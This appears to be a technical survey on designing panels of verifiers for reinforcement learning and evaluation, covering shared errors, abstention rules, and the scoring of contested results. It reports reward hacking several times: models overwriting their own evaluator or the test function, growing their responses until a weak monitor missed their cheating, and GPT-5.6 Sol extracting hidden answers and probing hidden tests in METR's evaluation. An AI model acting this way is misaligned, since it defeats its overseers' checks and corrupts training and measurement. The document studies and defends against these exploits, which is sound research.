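Verifiers that compare outputs with the same reference answers are all affected by mistakes in those answers. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of graded reasoning steps. A second model judge that sees the same wrong answer key will probably repeat the error. To reduce this risk, the designer can have one verifier solve the problem without the key or, for an equation, check the answer by substituting it back in.

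Shared tools are easier to overlook. Two judges may use the same software to find the final answer in a long response, or the same library to decide whether two expressions are equal. One chain of checkers in the survey accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more, and every verifier that called it would have made the same mistake. The danger is greatest when the optimiser can alter the tool. In a study where a model could overwrite its own evaluator, the model was cheating in 99.9% of attempts by the end and solved 1.2% of the tasks. Separately written tools help with shared bugs, but preventing tampering requires at least one verifier to run where the optimiser has no write access.

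### The same evidence

Verifiers can also be wrong together because they rely on the same false information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) simulated panels that authorise changes to computer infrastructure, such as deleting a copy of a database. Each panel had three reviewers and needed two approvals. The panels approved 0.4% of unsafe changes when there was no fault, and 99.6% when a fault corrupted an observation that all three reviewers relied on.

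He and Yu then varied the models and the evidence separately, using several types of fault. The table shows the share of unsafe changes that the panels approved while a fault was active.

| Reviewers | Evidence | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | Shared | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models | Shared | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model | Separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |
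| Different models | Separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |

These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, as no language model took part. Each simulated reviewer that received corrupted evidence erred with a fixed probability (94% for the observation fault). He and Yu also left out faults common to a model family, so the simulation could not show any benefit from using different models. It therefore shows how far bad evidence can spread through a panel, but not that using different models is pointless. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks for repeating the comparison with real models.

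Their method of tracing evidence to its source is useful even without the simulation. They count the smallest number of source faults that could reach enough reviewers to authorise an action. If two reviewers must agree and they query different monitoring services, the count is two, unless both services read from the same database, in which case it is one. In one of the prepared tasks, a monitoring metric wrongly shows that a database is idle, while network traffic and the database's transaction records show that people are using it. Giving each reviewer a different one of these sources makes it much harder for a single fault to mislead the whole panel. In the simulation, it also raised the disagreement rate from 26% to 91%, which would alert the designer to a corrupted source.

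The most dangerous evidence for a panel to share is whatever comes from the optimiser it is judging. If the model judge and a human reviewer both read the coding agent's summary of its changes, a misleading summary can deceive them both. At least one of them should read the code and the original request without the summary.

### The same written specification

A panel can also apply its instructions correctly and still reward the wrong thing. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues separated the judge's errors from those of the rubric, the list of criteria for a good answer used in training. They counted a new credit as wrong only when all three members of their reference panel, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, rejected it. Their weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited more and more medical criteria as training went on. On scientific questions, its share of wrong credits rose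 from 63% to 75%, while the share under the stronger GPT-OSS-120B showed no upward trend.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only some parts of a criterion, treated an implied claim as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these mistakes reflect the difficulty of checking rubrics more than the blind spots of a particular model. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, since some criteria would be hard for any judge. But both judges came from OpenAI, and the count excludes any error that even one reference model also made.

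Using the stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubric. On medical questions, the three reference models preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's for 86% of prompts when they judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original model's answer for 78% of prompts. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to criteria that reward including something, and only 9% to criteria about truth or things to avoid. The model could therefore score higher by writing longer answers with more claims, some of them false.

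Adding judges that use the same rubric would not fix this problem. A judge given only the question and the answer can reveal it, as happened here, though three language models may also share style preferences that human experts would not. The two test suites in the coding example have the same weakness. Different people wrote them, but if both worked from a task description that never mentions empty files, both suites may omit that case. The designer could ask someone who knows how people will use the program to write more tests without reading the description.

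Early work on N-version programming tried separate specifications. Knight and Leveson describe one project in which engineers checked two independently written formal specifications against each other before anyone wrote a program. In another, one person wrote specifications in three languages, which they considered independent only in syntax. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for the faults in their own experiment, since earlier use had exposed its ambiguities. But Ron and colleagues traced some failures to a remaining ambiguity about how to measure an angle, which mattered because the programs compared numbers with limited precision.

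### Proofs of the wrong statement

Accurate verifiers cannot correct a faulty specification, and formal proof is the clearest example. Lean, a widely used proof system, has a small program called a kernel that checks every step of a proof. A second, separately written checker protects against bugs in the kernel. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the problem its author had in mind.

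Suppose an author means to state a theorem about prime numbers but accidentally restricts it to even primes greater than 2. There are no such numbers, so the statement is true whatever it claims about them, and every correct checker will accept a proof of it. Optimising for accepted proofs would favour such cases. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ is 1 for these outputs, and adding proof checkers will not lower it.

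Errors of this kind are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 flaws, including vacuously true statements and statements that nobody could prove, and confirmed 398 of them by machine. In another study, a system that translated answers into formal statements and then proved them was right in 84.5% of the cases it accepted.

A panel for mathematical proofs therefore needs a member that checks whether the formal statement matches the original problem. A second person could formalise the problem without seeing the first version, and the proof checker could then confirm that the two versions are equivalent, though both people may still misread an ambiguous problem in the same way. Trying to derive a contradiction from the assumptions can expose statements that are true only because their assumptions are inconsistent, and testing small cases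 with known answers can expose other faulty statements.

### Designing and filtering proteins

Protein designers face a similar choice when they search for binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes how the BindCraft program adjusts a binder's sequence until it gets a high score from AlphaFold2 multimer, a network that predicts how proteins fit together. Other software then redesigns the parts of the binder away from the point of contact. Finally, BindCraft filters the designs with scores from the physics-based program PyRosetta and with AlphaFold2 monomer, a version of the network never trained on complexes of several proteins. The paper calls this last step an orthogonal check.

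The two networks were trained on different data, but both are versions of AlphaFold2 and may share errors. *De novo design of high-affinity binders of bioactive helical peptides* warns that optimising directly against such a predictor may generate adversarial sequences, the protein equivalent of an exploit. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* mentions a hypothesis that methods like BindCraft outperform others partly because the predictor that guides the search also filters the results. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* reports that between 10% and 100% of BindCraft's designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. So the designs are not all exploits, but these success rates are for the whole program and do not show how much the monomer check contributes.

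*Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* compared ways to tell binders from non-binders among about a million designs already tested in laboratories. An energy score was of little use because the designs had already passed a strict filter based on it. A deep-learning method that had played no part in selecting the designs could partly distinguish them. Similarly, a verifier that the optimiser has already satisfied is a poor final check.

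### Picking the next member

A less accurate verifier can improve a panel more than a more accurate one. Suppose the coding panel still accepts about 24 wrong attempts unanimously, and its designer can add one of two verifiers. The first accepts only 4% of wrong attempts, but these include the whole blind spot. The second accepts 30%, independently of what the panel accepts. Alone, the first would accept 32 wrong attempts and the second 240. But adding the first to the unanimous panel would leave wrong acceptances at about 24, while adding the second would reduce them to about seven.

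This works only if the new member can block an acceptance. If the designer also relaxes the rule to three approvals out of four, the original members can still pass all 24 attempts in the blind spot without the new member's approval. Loosening the rule as the panel grows is a good idea when verifiers are independent, but here it would cancel the benefit. Similarly, He and Yu prove that adding reviewers while keeping the required number of approvals fixed cannot increase the number of source faults needed to mislead a panel.

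A new verifier may also reject correct work. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which language models wrote tests to repair weak test suites, and 62% of these tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution. The designer should therefore measure every candidate verifier on correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

The following order is a matter of judgement, because none of these studies compared the choices while an optimiser was training against the panel.

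1. Choose the candidate that rejects the most wrong outputs among those the current panel accepts unanimously, as long as it still accepts nearly all correct ones.
2. Prefer a candidate that works from the original goal over one that applies the panel's existing rubric, test plan or formal statement.
3. Give the candidate evidence and reference answers from a different source, and trace both back far enough to be sure that the source is different.
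4. Prefer a new method of checking, for instance running the code if the other members only read it.
5. Run the candidate with tools that the other members do not use and the optimiser cannot alter.
6. If the candidate has to be a language model, take it from a different developer and do not count a new prompt or another sample from an existing member as a new verifier.
7. Use individual accuracy to decide between candidates that are otherwise equal.

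## When to abstain on a contested result

Verifiers that fail in different ways also disagree more often, so the designer of a varied panel has to decide how to count the disagreements. A result is contested if some verifiers accept it and others reject it. Any k-of-n rule counts it as a success or a failure, but the panel can also abstain and count it as neither. In training, the algorithm then excludes the output from the update. When the panel chooses one answer from many candidates, it can skip the contested ones or refer them to a person. Abstention in a published score raises separate problems because it changes what the total means.

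### Chow's rule

The rule for when to abstain comes from research on machines that read characters. Chow (1957) let such a machine leave a character unnamed, and scored errors, abstentions and correct readings separately. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for abstaining and how abstentions trade off against errors. Researchers in this field call an abstention a rejection, but here rejection still means a verdict that an output is wrong.

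For a panel, let q be the probability that an output is correct, given which verifiers accepted it. Let F be the cost of a false acceptance, M the cost of a false rejection and S the cost of abstaining, such as the computation wasted on the output or the time of the person who has to look at it. The expected costs are then

- (1 − q) · F for accepting the output;
- q · M for rejecting it;
- S for abstaining.

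Abstaining is cheapest when

S/M < q < 1 − S/F.

Early work on Chow's rule usually assigned the same loss to both kinds of error. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, derives the general version, in which the losses can differ. No value of q satisfies the condition unless S is below F · M/(F + M). If both errors have a loss of 1, abstaining can be the better choice only if its loss is below 0.5.

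Suppose that in the coding example a false acceptance costs 5, a false rejection 1 and an abstention 0.3. The limit on S is then 0.83, and the panel should abstain when q is between 30% and 94%. The table shows q and the expected cost of each decision for the agent's 1,000 attempts, assuming the three verifiers err independently.

| Verifiers that accept | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts | q | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of abstaining |
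|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 171 | 1 | 99.5% | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Two | 27 | 22 | 56% | 2.22 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| One | 1 | 194 | 0.7% | 4.96 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| None | 0 | 583 | 0% | 5.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The panel should therefore abstain when two of the three verifiers accept an attempt, and reject when only one does. Over all 1,000 attempts, this policy incurs a total penalty of about 20, compared with 33 if the panel rejects every contested attempt. Abstaining on every contested attempt would incur 77, because the panel would add a penalty of 0.3 for each of the 196 attempts with a single approval, nearly all of which are wrong.

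The best decision also changes as the agent improves. With the same verifiers and penalties, the panel should reject attempts that receive a two-to-one vote when fewer than 8% of all attempts are correct, abstain on them when 8% to 76% are correct, and accept them when more than 76% are correct.

Shared errors affect unanimous results as well. With the 3% blind spot, q rises to 71% for two-to-one attempts, so the designer should still abstain. But for unanimous acceptances it falls from 99.5% to 88%, below the 94% needed for acceptance. At that threshold, the designer should not accept any attempt on the panel's verdict alone, and needs a more trusted check.

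The rule depends on a good estimate of q. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. In a worked example in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), decisions cost significantly more with poorly calibrated scores than with calibrated ones. (Scores are calibrated if, for instance, outputs with an estimated q of 70% are correct 70% of the time.)

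The labelled sample used to count joint errors can also be used to estimate q for each vote pattern, without assuming independence. If 27 of 49 two-to-one attempts are correct, the 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 40% to 69%. The whole interval lies between 30% and 94%, so the designer can already decide to abstain. If it is too hard to quantify how bad errors and abstentions are, the designer can instead limit the share of outputs on which the panel may abstain and look for the best performance within that limit. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes this approach.

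### How often contested outputs are correct

The number of approvals determines q only if the verifiers have the same error rates. Suppose two verifiers accept an attempt and the third rejects it. In the coding example, the third verifier rejects 5% of correct work, so q is 56%. If it rejected only 1% of correct work, q would be 20% and the panel should reject the attempt. If it rejected 20%, q would be 83%.

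Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how often code was wrong when it passed one test suite but failed another. The tasks were short Python problems with an original suite of about three tests per task and a later suite of about 105 automatically generated tests. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the original suite and collected the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the later one.

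An audit of all these programs confirmed that 47.6% were wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. Most of the other disputes arose because the later suite rejected correct code, used inputs that the task did not allow, required a particular convention or hit a time limit. Zhang did not prove all the remaining programs correct, so q was at most about 52%. For two other models it was at most 55% and 37%. At the costs above, the designer should abstain in all three cases, though only by a narrow margin in the last.

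These averages combine tasks that differ widely. When Zhang gave every task equal weight, 81% of the disputed programs were wrong, so q on the average task is at most 19% and rejection is the better choice. Tasks with faulty tests must have supplied many of the innocent disputes.

Repairing such tests is better than abstaining on their results indefinitely, and a designer can find many of the weak suites before training. Zhang ran both suites on 16 attempts per task by the untrained model, and the disputes in this sample largely predicted which tasks would produce disputed rewards in training (rank correlation 0.80). Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the disputed rewards.

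In the experiment with incomplete test suites mentioned earlier, the disputed rewards had little effect on what the model learned. The first copy earned 8.4 percentage points more reward than a second copy that Zhang trained on the later suite, but its accuracy on new tasks was only 0.2 points lower, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points for this difference.

The untrained model had already produced the same kinds of wrong program, so a false acceptance did little harm in this setting. It would do far more if the optimiser could repeat it reliably, as with the "python" trigger. Zhang's result also covers only small models trained for 400 steps, and neither copy was trained with a panel that abstained.

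In another experiment, every dispute was a false rejection. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers to mathematics questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or a line break. One configuration of a widely used checker looks for answers in LaTeX, the usual notation for typesetting mathematics, and another looks for plain expressions. The two disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the LaTeX configuration's false rejections.

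For these disputes q is 100%, but only because Xin included no wrong answers among the rewrites. A separate test suggests that q would also be high for some real outputs. When Xin gave the checkers answers that were off by one, both configurations rejected them all, so a wrong answer of that kind would not cause a dispute, whereas a correct answer with a stray full stop often would. The designer should clean up the format of answers before checking them, so that these disputes don't arise and there is no need to abstain.

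Xin also separates rejections from cases in which a checker crashes or runs out of time. One checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten answers but was right about all the others. A panel that counted these missing verdicts as rejections would create disputes over correct answers. The designer should record missing verdicts separately and calculate q for the verifiers that responded.

Disputed outputs can also be mostly wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which most of the samples the verifiers disagreed on were incorrect, apparently because model judges accepted too many outputs. A designer therefore cannot reuse another panel's q, even if that panel judges the same kind of task.

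### Contested outputs in a training group

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at one task. The panel unanimously accepts three correct attempts and unanimously rejects three wrong ones. The other two are contested. One is correct, and the other is an exploit that fools two of the three verifiers. The table shows the advantage of each attempt under a group-relative algorithm.

| Treatment of contested attempts | Each accepted attempt | Each rejected attempt | Contested correct attempt | Contested exploit |
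|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| Score 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Masked | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Scored by a perfect verifier | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

Scoring contested attempts as 1 reinforces the exploit as strongly as correct work, while scoring them as 0 discourages the correct attempt as strongly as the exploit. Abstaining during training means masking the two attempts, which avoids both errors. In this group, masking also gives the other six attempts the same advantages that a perfect verifier would. The algorithm must remove the masked attempts before it calculates the mean and standard deviation. If it scored them as 0 and removed them afterwards, the accepted attempts would have an advantage of +1.29 and the rejected ones −0.77, so the remaining advantages would no longer sum to zero.

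If the agent can turn failures into disputes at will, masking removes the penalty for them. Suppose a later group has four correct attempts that are unanimously accepted and four exploits that each fool two verifiers. If contested attempts score 0, each exploit has an advantage of −1 and becomes less common. If they are masked, only the accepted attempts remain. These all have the same reward, so every advantage is zero and nothing discourages the exploit.

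Masking can also remove the hardest cases. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, working without a reference answer, rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest. If three such verifiers erred independently, about 75% of correct answers to the hardest problems would be contested, and 2% of those to the easiest. Masking every contested answer would leave the agent with few successes to learn from on the hardest problems, where it needs them most.

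Masking an attempt wastes the computation the agent used to produce it. In the coding example, masking all contested results would discard 24% of attempts, so the designer would need about a third more attempts to have the same number left. Masking only two-to-one results would discard 5%.

The loss is worse when every acceptance in a group is contested. In Zhang's main experiment, the later test suite would have rejected every rewarded program in 11.9% of the groups that had at least one. Masking the disputed programs would leave such a group with only failures, and so with no signal. Masking has a similarly mixed record in its most familiar use, on outputs cut off by a length limit. Gupta and Joshi report that it helped when the limit was short but not when it was long.

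### Penalties against screening

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, compares two treatments, one similar to scoring a contested output as 0 and one similar to masking it. The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on LeetCode programming problems. Without intervention, the model passed with wrong code in 79% of evaluation attempts by overwriting the function that ran the tests.

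A monitor then flagged suspected cheating. In some runs the experimenters gave a flagged attempt a penalty equal to the reward for passing the tests, and in others they excluded it from the update. They used several monitors: an exact one, copies of it with some verdicts flipped, a probe that read the model's activations, and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. They ran each combination with three random seeds.

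Penalties prevented cheating more reliably than screening. Out of an equal number of runs with each method, one run with penalties and four with screening ended with a cheating rate above 20%. Even with the exact monitor, screening left a cheating rate of 0.9%, while penalties brought it to about zero. The experimenters suggest that screening removed the successful cheating but did not stop the growth of related behaviour, such as overwriting the test function alongside a correct solution.

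Penalties harmed coding performance more than screening did when the monitor was inaccurate. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with penalties scored 2.3 percentage points lower than those trained with screening (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). When the monitor wrongly flags an innocent solution, a penalty teaches the model to avoid whatever was in it, whereas screening only discards it. The Claude judge caught about 85% to 95% of the cheating but was about 50% accurate overall during training. Penalizing the solutions it flagged still protected against cheating, though the model learned less well, while screening them out failed in two of three runs.

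One of the failed runs shows how an optimiser can get past a screen. The judge was less accurate on long responses, and the model's responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens (word fragments). The judge then screened out nearly every attempt. The few left in each update were almost all cheating that the judge had missed, so they had a large effect on training. A designer who masks contested results should therefore track the share masked and stop training if it rises sharply.

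A penalty can also be too small. In the benchmark, any attempt in the right format earned 0.5 and passing the tests added 3. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that caught 90% of cheating, a cheating attempt earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

on average, which is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. The penalty must exceed 3/0.9, or about 3.3, before cheating earns less than an honest failure. The same calculation applies to a panel whose dissenting verifier sometimes misses an exploit. Scoring contested attempts as 0 may then be too mild on tasks that the agent rarely solves, because the exploit still earns full reward whenever the dissenter errs.

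These results fit the abstention rule. Penalties work best when nearly everything the monitor flags is cheating, so that q is low, while screening does less harm than penalties when many flagged attempts are innocent. But the evidence comes from one small model and one loophole, and the monitor looks for cheating, whereas a verifier may dissent for any reason.

### Appeals to another verifier

Instead of abstaining, the designer can send contested results to another verifier. Suppose, in the coding example, a fourth verifier, independent of the others, judges only the 49 two-to-one attempts. If it accepts 5% of incorrect attempts and rejects 5% of correct ones, it passes about 26 correct attempts and one incorrect one. Accepting its verdicts gives a loss of 6.8, compared with 14.6 for abstaining on all 49, so an appeal is worthwhile if it adds less than about 0.16 to the loss per attempt.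 The appeal verifier must be fairly accurate, because if it accepted 10% of incorrect attempts, q would be only 92% for the attempts it passed, and the panel should still abstain on those.

With such an appeal, the panel in effect follows a three-of-four rule, and the fourth verifier runs only when its vote can change the result. This takes much less compute than running it on every attempt, but the fourth verifier never checks unanimous acceptances, so it cannot catch attempts that the other three all wrongly accept.

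Experiments with appeals have had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which a small language model called TinyV rechecked mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. This improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened training steps by 6%. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, also used TinyV for appeals. On average across six mathematics benchmarks, three of their four models scored 1.5 to 1.8 points lower with appeals than with the rules alone, and the fourth scored 0.4 higher. An appeal verifier that accepts too many wrong answers could cause such a loss, but neither set of results establishes the cause.

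### Correcting for known error rates

Cai and colleagues got better results by using the appeals to estimate how often the rules were wrong. Their method starts from the false acceptance rate a and the false rejection rate b. What they call the backward correction replaces a reward r of 0 or 1 with

(r − a)/(1 − a − b).

For a test suite with the rates in the coding example, an accepted attempt scores 1.06 and a rejected one −0.12. Averaged over the suite's errors, a correct attempt scores exactly 1 and a wrong one 0. The correction becomes unstable when a + b is close to 1, because the divisor is close to zero.

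Their forward correction needs only b. It gives accepted attempts a weight of b and rejected ones a weight of b − 1, or 0.05 and −0.95 in the example. Correct attempts then average a weight of zero and wrong ones −0.85, so the update points in the right direction, making wrong attempts less likely. Cai and colleagues estimated b during training by sending a random sample of the rejected answers to TinyV. All four models scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher with this correction than with the uncorrected rules.

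Applying the backward correction to the reward has no effect if a group-relative algorithm then normalises that reward. The correction only shifts and rescales a reward with two values, and subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation undoes the shift and the rescaling. Cai and colleagues therefore apply both corrections later in the update, where this normalisation cannot cancel them.

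Both corrections assume that errors depend only on whether the output is correct. Cai and colleagues tested a case where false rejections also depended on the answer's format. Accuracy still averaged 31.9% with the forward correction, compared with 17.6% without correction. But Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when wrong reference answers were drawn from the model's own mistakes. They found no test of either correction against an exploitable error. A correction based on average error rates cannot distinguish a contested exploit from a contested correct answer any better than the panel can.

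### Soft weights

A panel can also give partial credit, and the natural amount is q. In the coding example, unanimous acceptance earns 0.995, two approvals out of three earn 0.56, and a single approval earns 0.007. Partial credit uses more of the information in the votes than a strict rule does, and it needs no sharp threshold.

Gupta and Joshi report one experiment that favours soft weights. A model trained without an answer key, treating the most common answer among its own attempts as correct. The experimenters added a verifier that checked the answers with software tools, but only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted were right. When its verdicts adjusted the weight of each vote, the method beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. When the same verifier filtered answers out, it made results worse. This suggests that a verifier too unreliable to exclude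 answers can still provide useful evidence.

Partial credit is more dangerous against an exploitable error. Under these weights, the untrained agent's attempts earn 0.20 on average, while an exploit that always fools two verifiers and fools the third 10% of the time earns about 0.60. Training would therefore favour an output that is always wrong. Under unanimity, the same exploit earns less than an ordinary attempt.

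Lowering the partial credit may not help on hard tasks. If seven of eight attempts score 0 and the eighth earns any partial credit, the eighth attempt's advantage is +2.6, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. Some algorithms omit this division, so a small credit has a small effect in them.

A designer can reasonably use soft weights where the verifiers' errors look random, and score contested outputs as 0 where the optimiser could learn to cause the dispute. Masking suits disputes that often arise without reward gaming and that the optimiser cannot easily produce. This advice is based on reasoning about the payoffs, because no study has compared all these treatments on one panel during training.

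The designer should also review this choice regularly, because training can change q. In the coding example, two-to-one results include 27 correct and 22 wrong attempts per 1,000. If training raised the number of wrong ones above 63 while the number of correct ones stayed the same, q would fall below 30% and the panel should reject these results instead of abstaining. Two-to-one results would then have risen from 49 to more than 90 per 1,000. The designer can see that increase without labels, and should respond by labelling a new sample of contested results.

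## Reporting contested successes in an evaluation

When a panel grades an evaluation, the published score depends on how the evaluator counts results the verifiers disagree about. Suppose two test suites and a model judge check a system's work on 100 tasks. They all accept 50 results, all reject 30 and disagree about the other 20. The score is 70% if these contested results count as passes, 50% if they count as failures, and 62.5% (50 of 80) if the evaluator drops them.

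If the evaluator drops contested cases, the score is P/(P + F), where P is the number of agreed passes and F is the number of agreed failures. This avoids taking a side on those cases, but a system can raise its score by having fewer agreed failures as well as by having more agreed passes. Suppose the system starts attaching persuasive explanations to its wrong answers, and the model judge now accepts ten of the 30 agreed failures while both test suites still reject them. Those ten become contested and are dropped, so F falls to 20 and the score rises, even though the system solves no more tasks than before.

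| Treatment of contested results | Original score | After ten failures become disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Count as passes | 70% | 80% |
| Count as failures | 50% | 50% |
| Drop | 62.5% | 71% |

An evaluator who drops the contested results implicitly assumes that they are correct as often as the rest. At that rate, 12.5 of the 20 would be correct, and the score on all 100 tasks would be 62.5%, the same as the score without them. This assumption is usually unsafe, because verifiers tend to disagree about particular kinds of output. It is false for the ten newly disputed results, which are all wrong. Dropping them removes the penalty for failure, as masking can during training.

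Evaluators already drop tasks for practical reasons. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 real software repairs because they do not run reliably on its infrastructure. Its published score for GPT-5 covered 477 tasks, and its score for Claude Sonnet 3.7 covered 489. A system that passes 358 of 477 tasks scores 75%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2%. Because the systems did not cause these exclusions, the exclusions matter mainly when two scores are a few points apart.

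### An interval in place of a single score

Let N be the number of tasks and C the number of contested results, of which an unknown number c are correct. If every agreed verdict is right, the true score is (P + c)/N. Since c can be anything from 0 to C, the true score lies between

P/N and (P + C)/N,

which is 50% to 70% in the example. The width of the interval is the contested share. When ten failures become disputes, the interval widens to 50% to 80%, so a reader can see that something has changed.

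The evaluator can narrow the interval by checking contested results with a more trusted method. Checking all 20 reduces it to a single number. If the evaluator checks ten at random and four are correct, the estimate for the whole set is 58%, though a sample of ten is too small to make it precise.

These limits apply only to the 100 tasks the system attempted. To extend them to similar tasks, the evaluator has to allow for sampling error at both ends. With exact 95% binomial limits, the interval becomes 40% to 79%.

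The interval also assumes that the agreed verdicts are right, but verifiers with shared errors can agree on a wrong verdict. If u of the attempts with an agreed pass are incorrect and v of those with an agreed failure are correct, the true score lies between (P − u)/N and (P + C + v)/N. The votes provide no information about u or v. The next table shows the effect for the coding agent's 1,000 attempts, of which 20% are correct. Each verifier keeps its usual error rates, and only the overlap between their errors changes from row to row.

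| Errors of the three verifiers | Contested share | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24% | 17.2% to 41.7% |
| Blind spot covering 3% of wrong attempts | 18% | 19.6% to 38.0% |
| Blind spot covering 5% of wrong attempts | 14% | 21.2% to 35.4% |
| Identical | 0% | 27.0% |

As the verifiers share more errors, the interval gets narrower and its lower end rises. With a 5% blind spot, the interval no longer contains the true rate. Three copies of one verifier never disagree, so they produce a single figure that looks precise but is seven points too high. A narrow interval is therefore reassuring only if the evaluator has other evidence that the verifiers fail in different ways.

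### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

How evaluators treat disputed successes can change the result of a real evaluation by far more than 20 points. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model's predicted chance of success is one half. To find it, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people need.

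METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR's estimate, published in June 2026, depends on how it scores such runs.

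| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left it without data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval around the 71-hour estimate. METR also regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with this set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a November 2026 update added tasks that take people far longer. Longer tasks may raise that limit, but evaluators would still have to decide how to score a run in which the model cheated.

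These three estimates show how contested successes can be scored, but they did not come from a panel vote. In the usual procedure, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide how to score them. They decide whether an apparent success broke the rules, whereas panel members disagree about whether an output is correct.

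### Second checks on SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench Verified, a system receives a description of a software problem and the code from before the fix. It writes a patch, which passes if it satisfies tests the system cannot see. Researchers have rechecked these tests and found that some incorrect patches pass and some correct ones fail.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the OpenAI model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one specific solution. For example, one set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the task description does not mention, so many valid patches would crash on import. Another 18.8% tested for features that the description did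 not specify, and 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the 500 even if all the others are sound. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of tasks are invalid, and notes that a looser criterion would put the figure near 5%. The difference between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's figures may partly reflect how strictly the reviewers judged.

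Flawed tests do not lower every system's score equally. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A system that has seen the original repair can therefore pass tests that reject a correct but different patch.

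Other checks have found incorrect patches that pass the tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect on average. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests and rejected 19.78% of the passing patches from the top 30 systems. The leading system dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the original and strengthened test suites form a panel of two, 62.2% of the leader's results are agreed passes and 16.6% are contested.

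Some of the contested patches may be correct, because stronger tests can reject correct work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues found new tests tied to the reference patch in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed them before the main evaluation. The rejection rate still depends on the assumptions about correctness built into the remaining tests.

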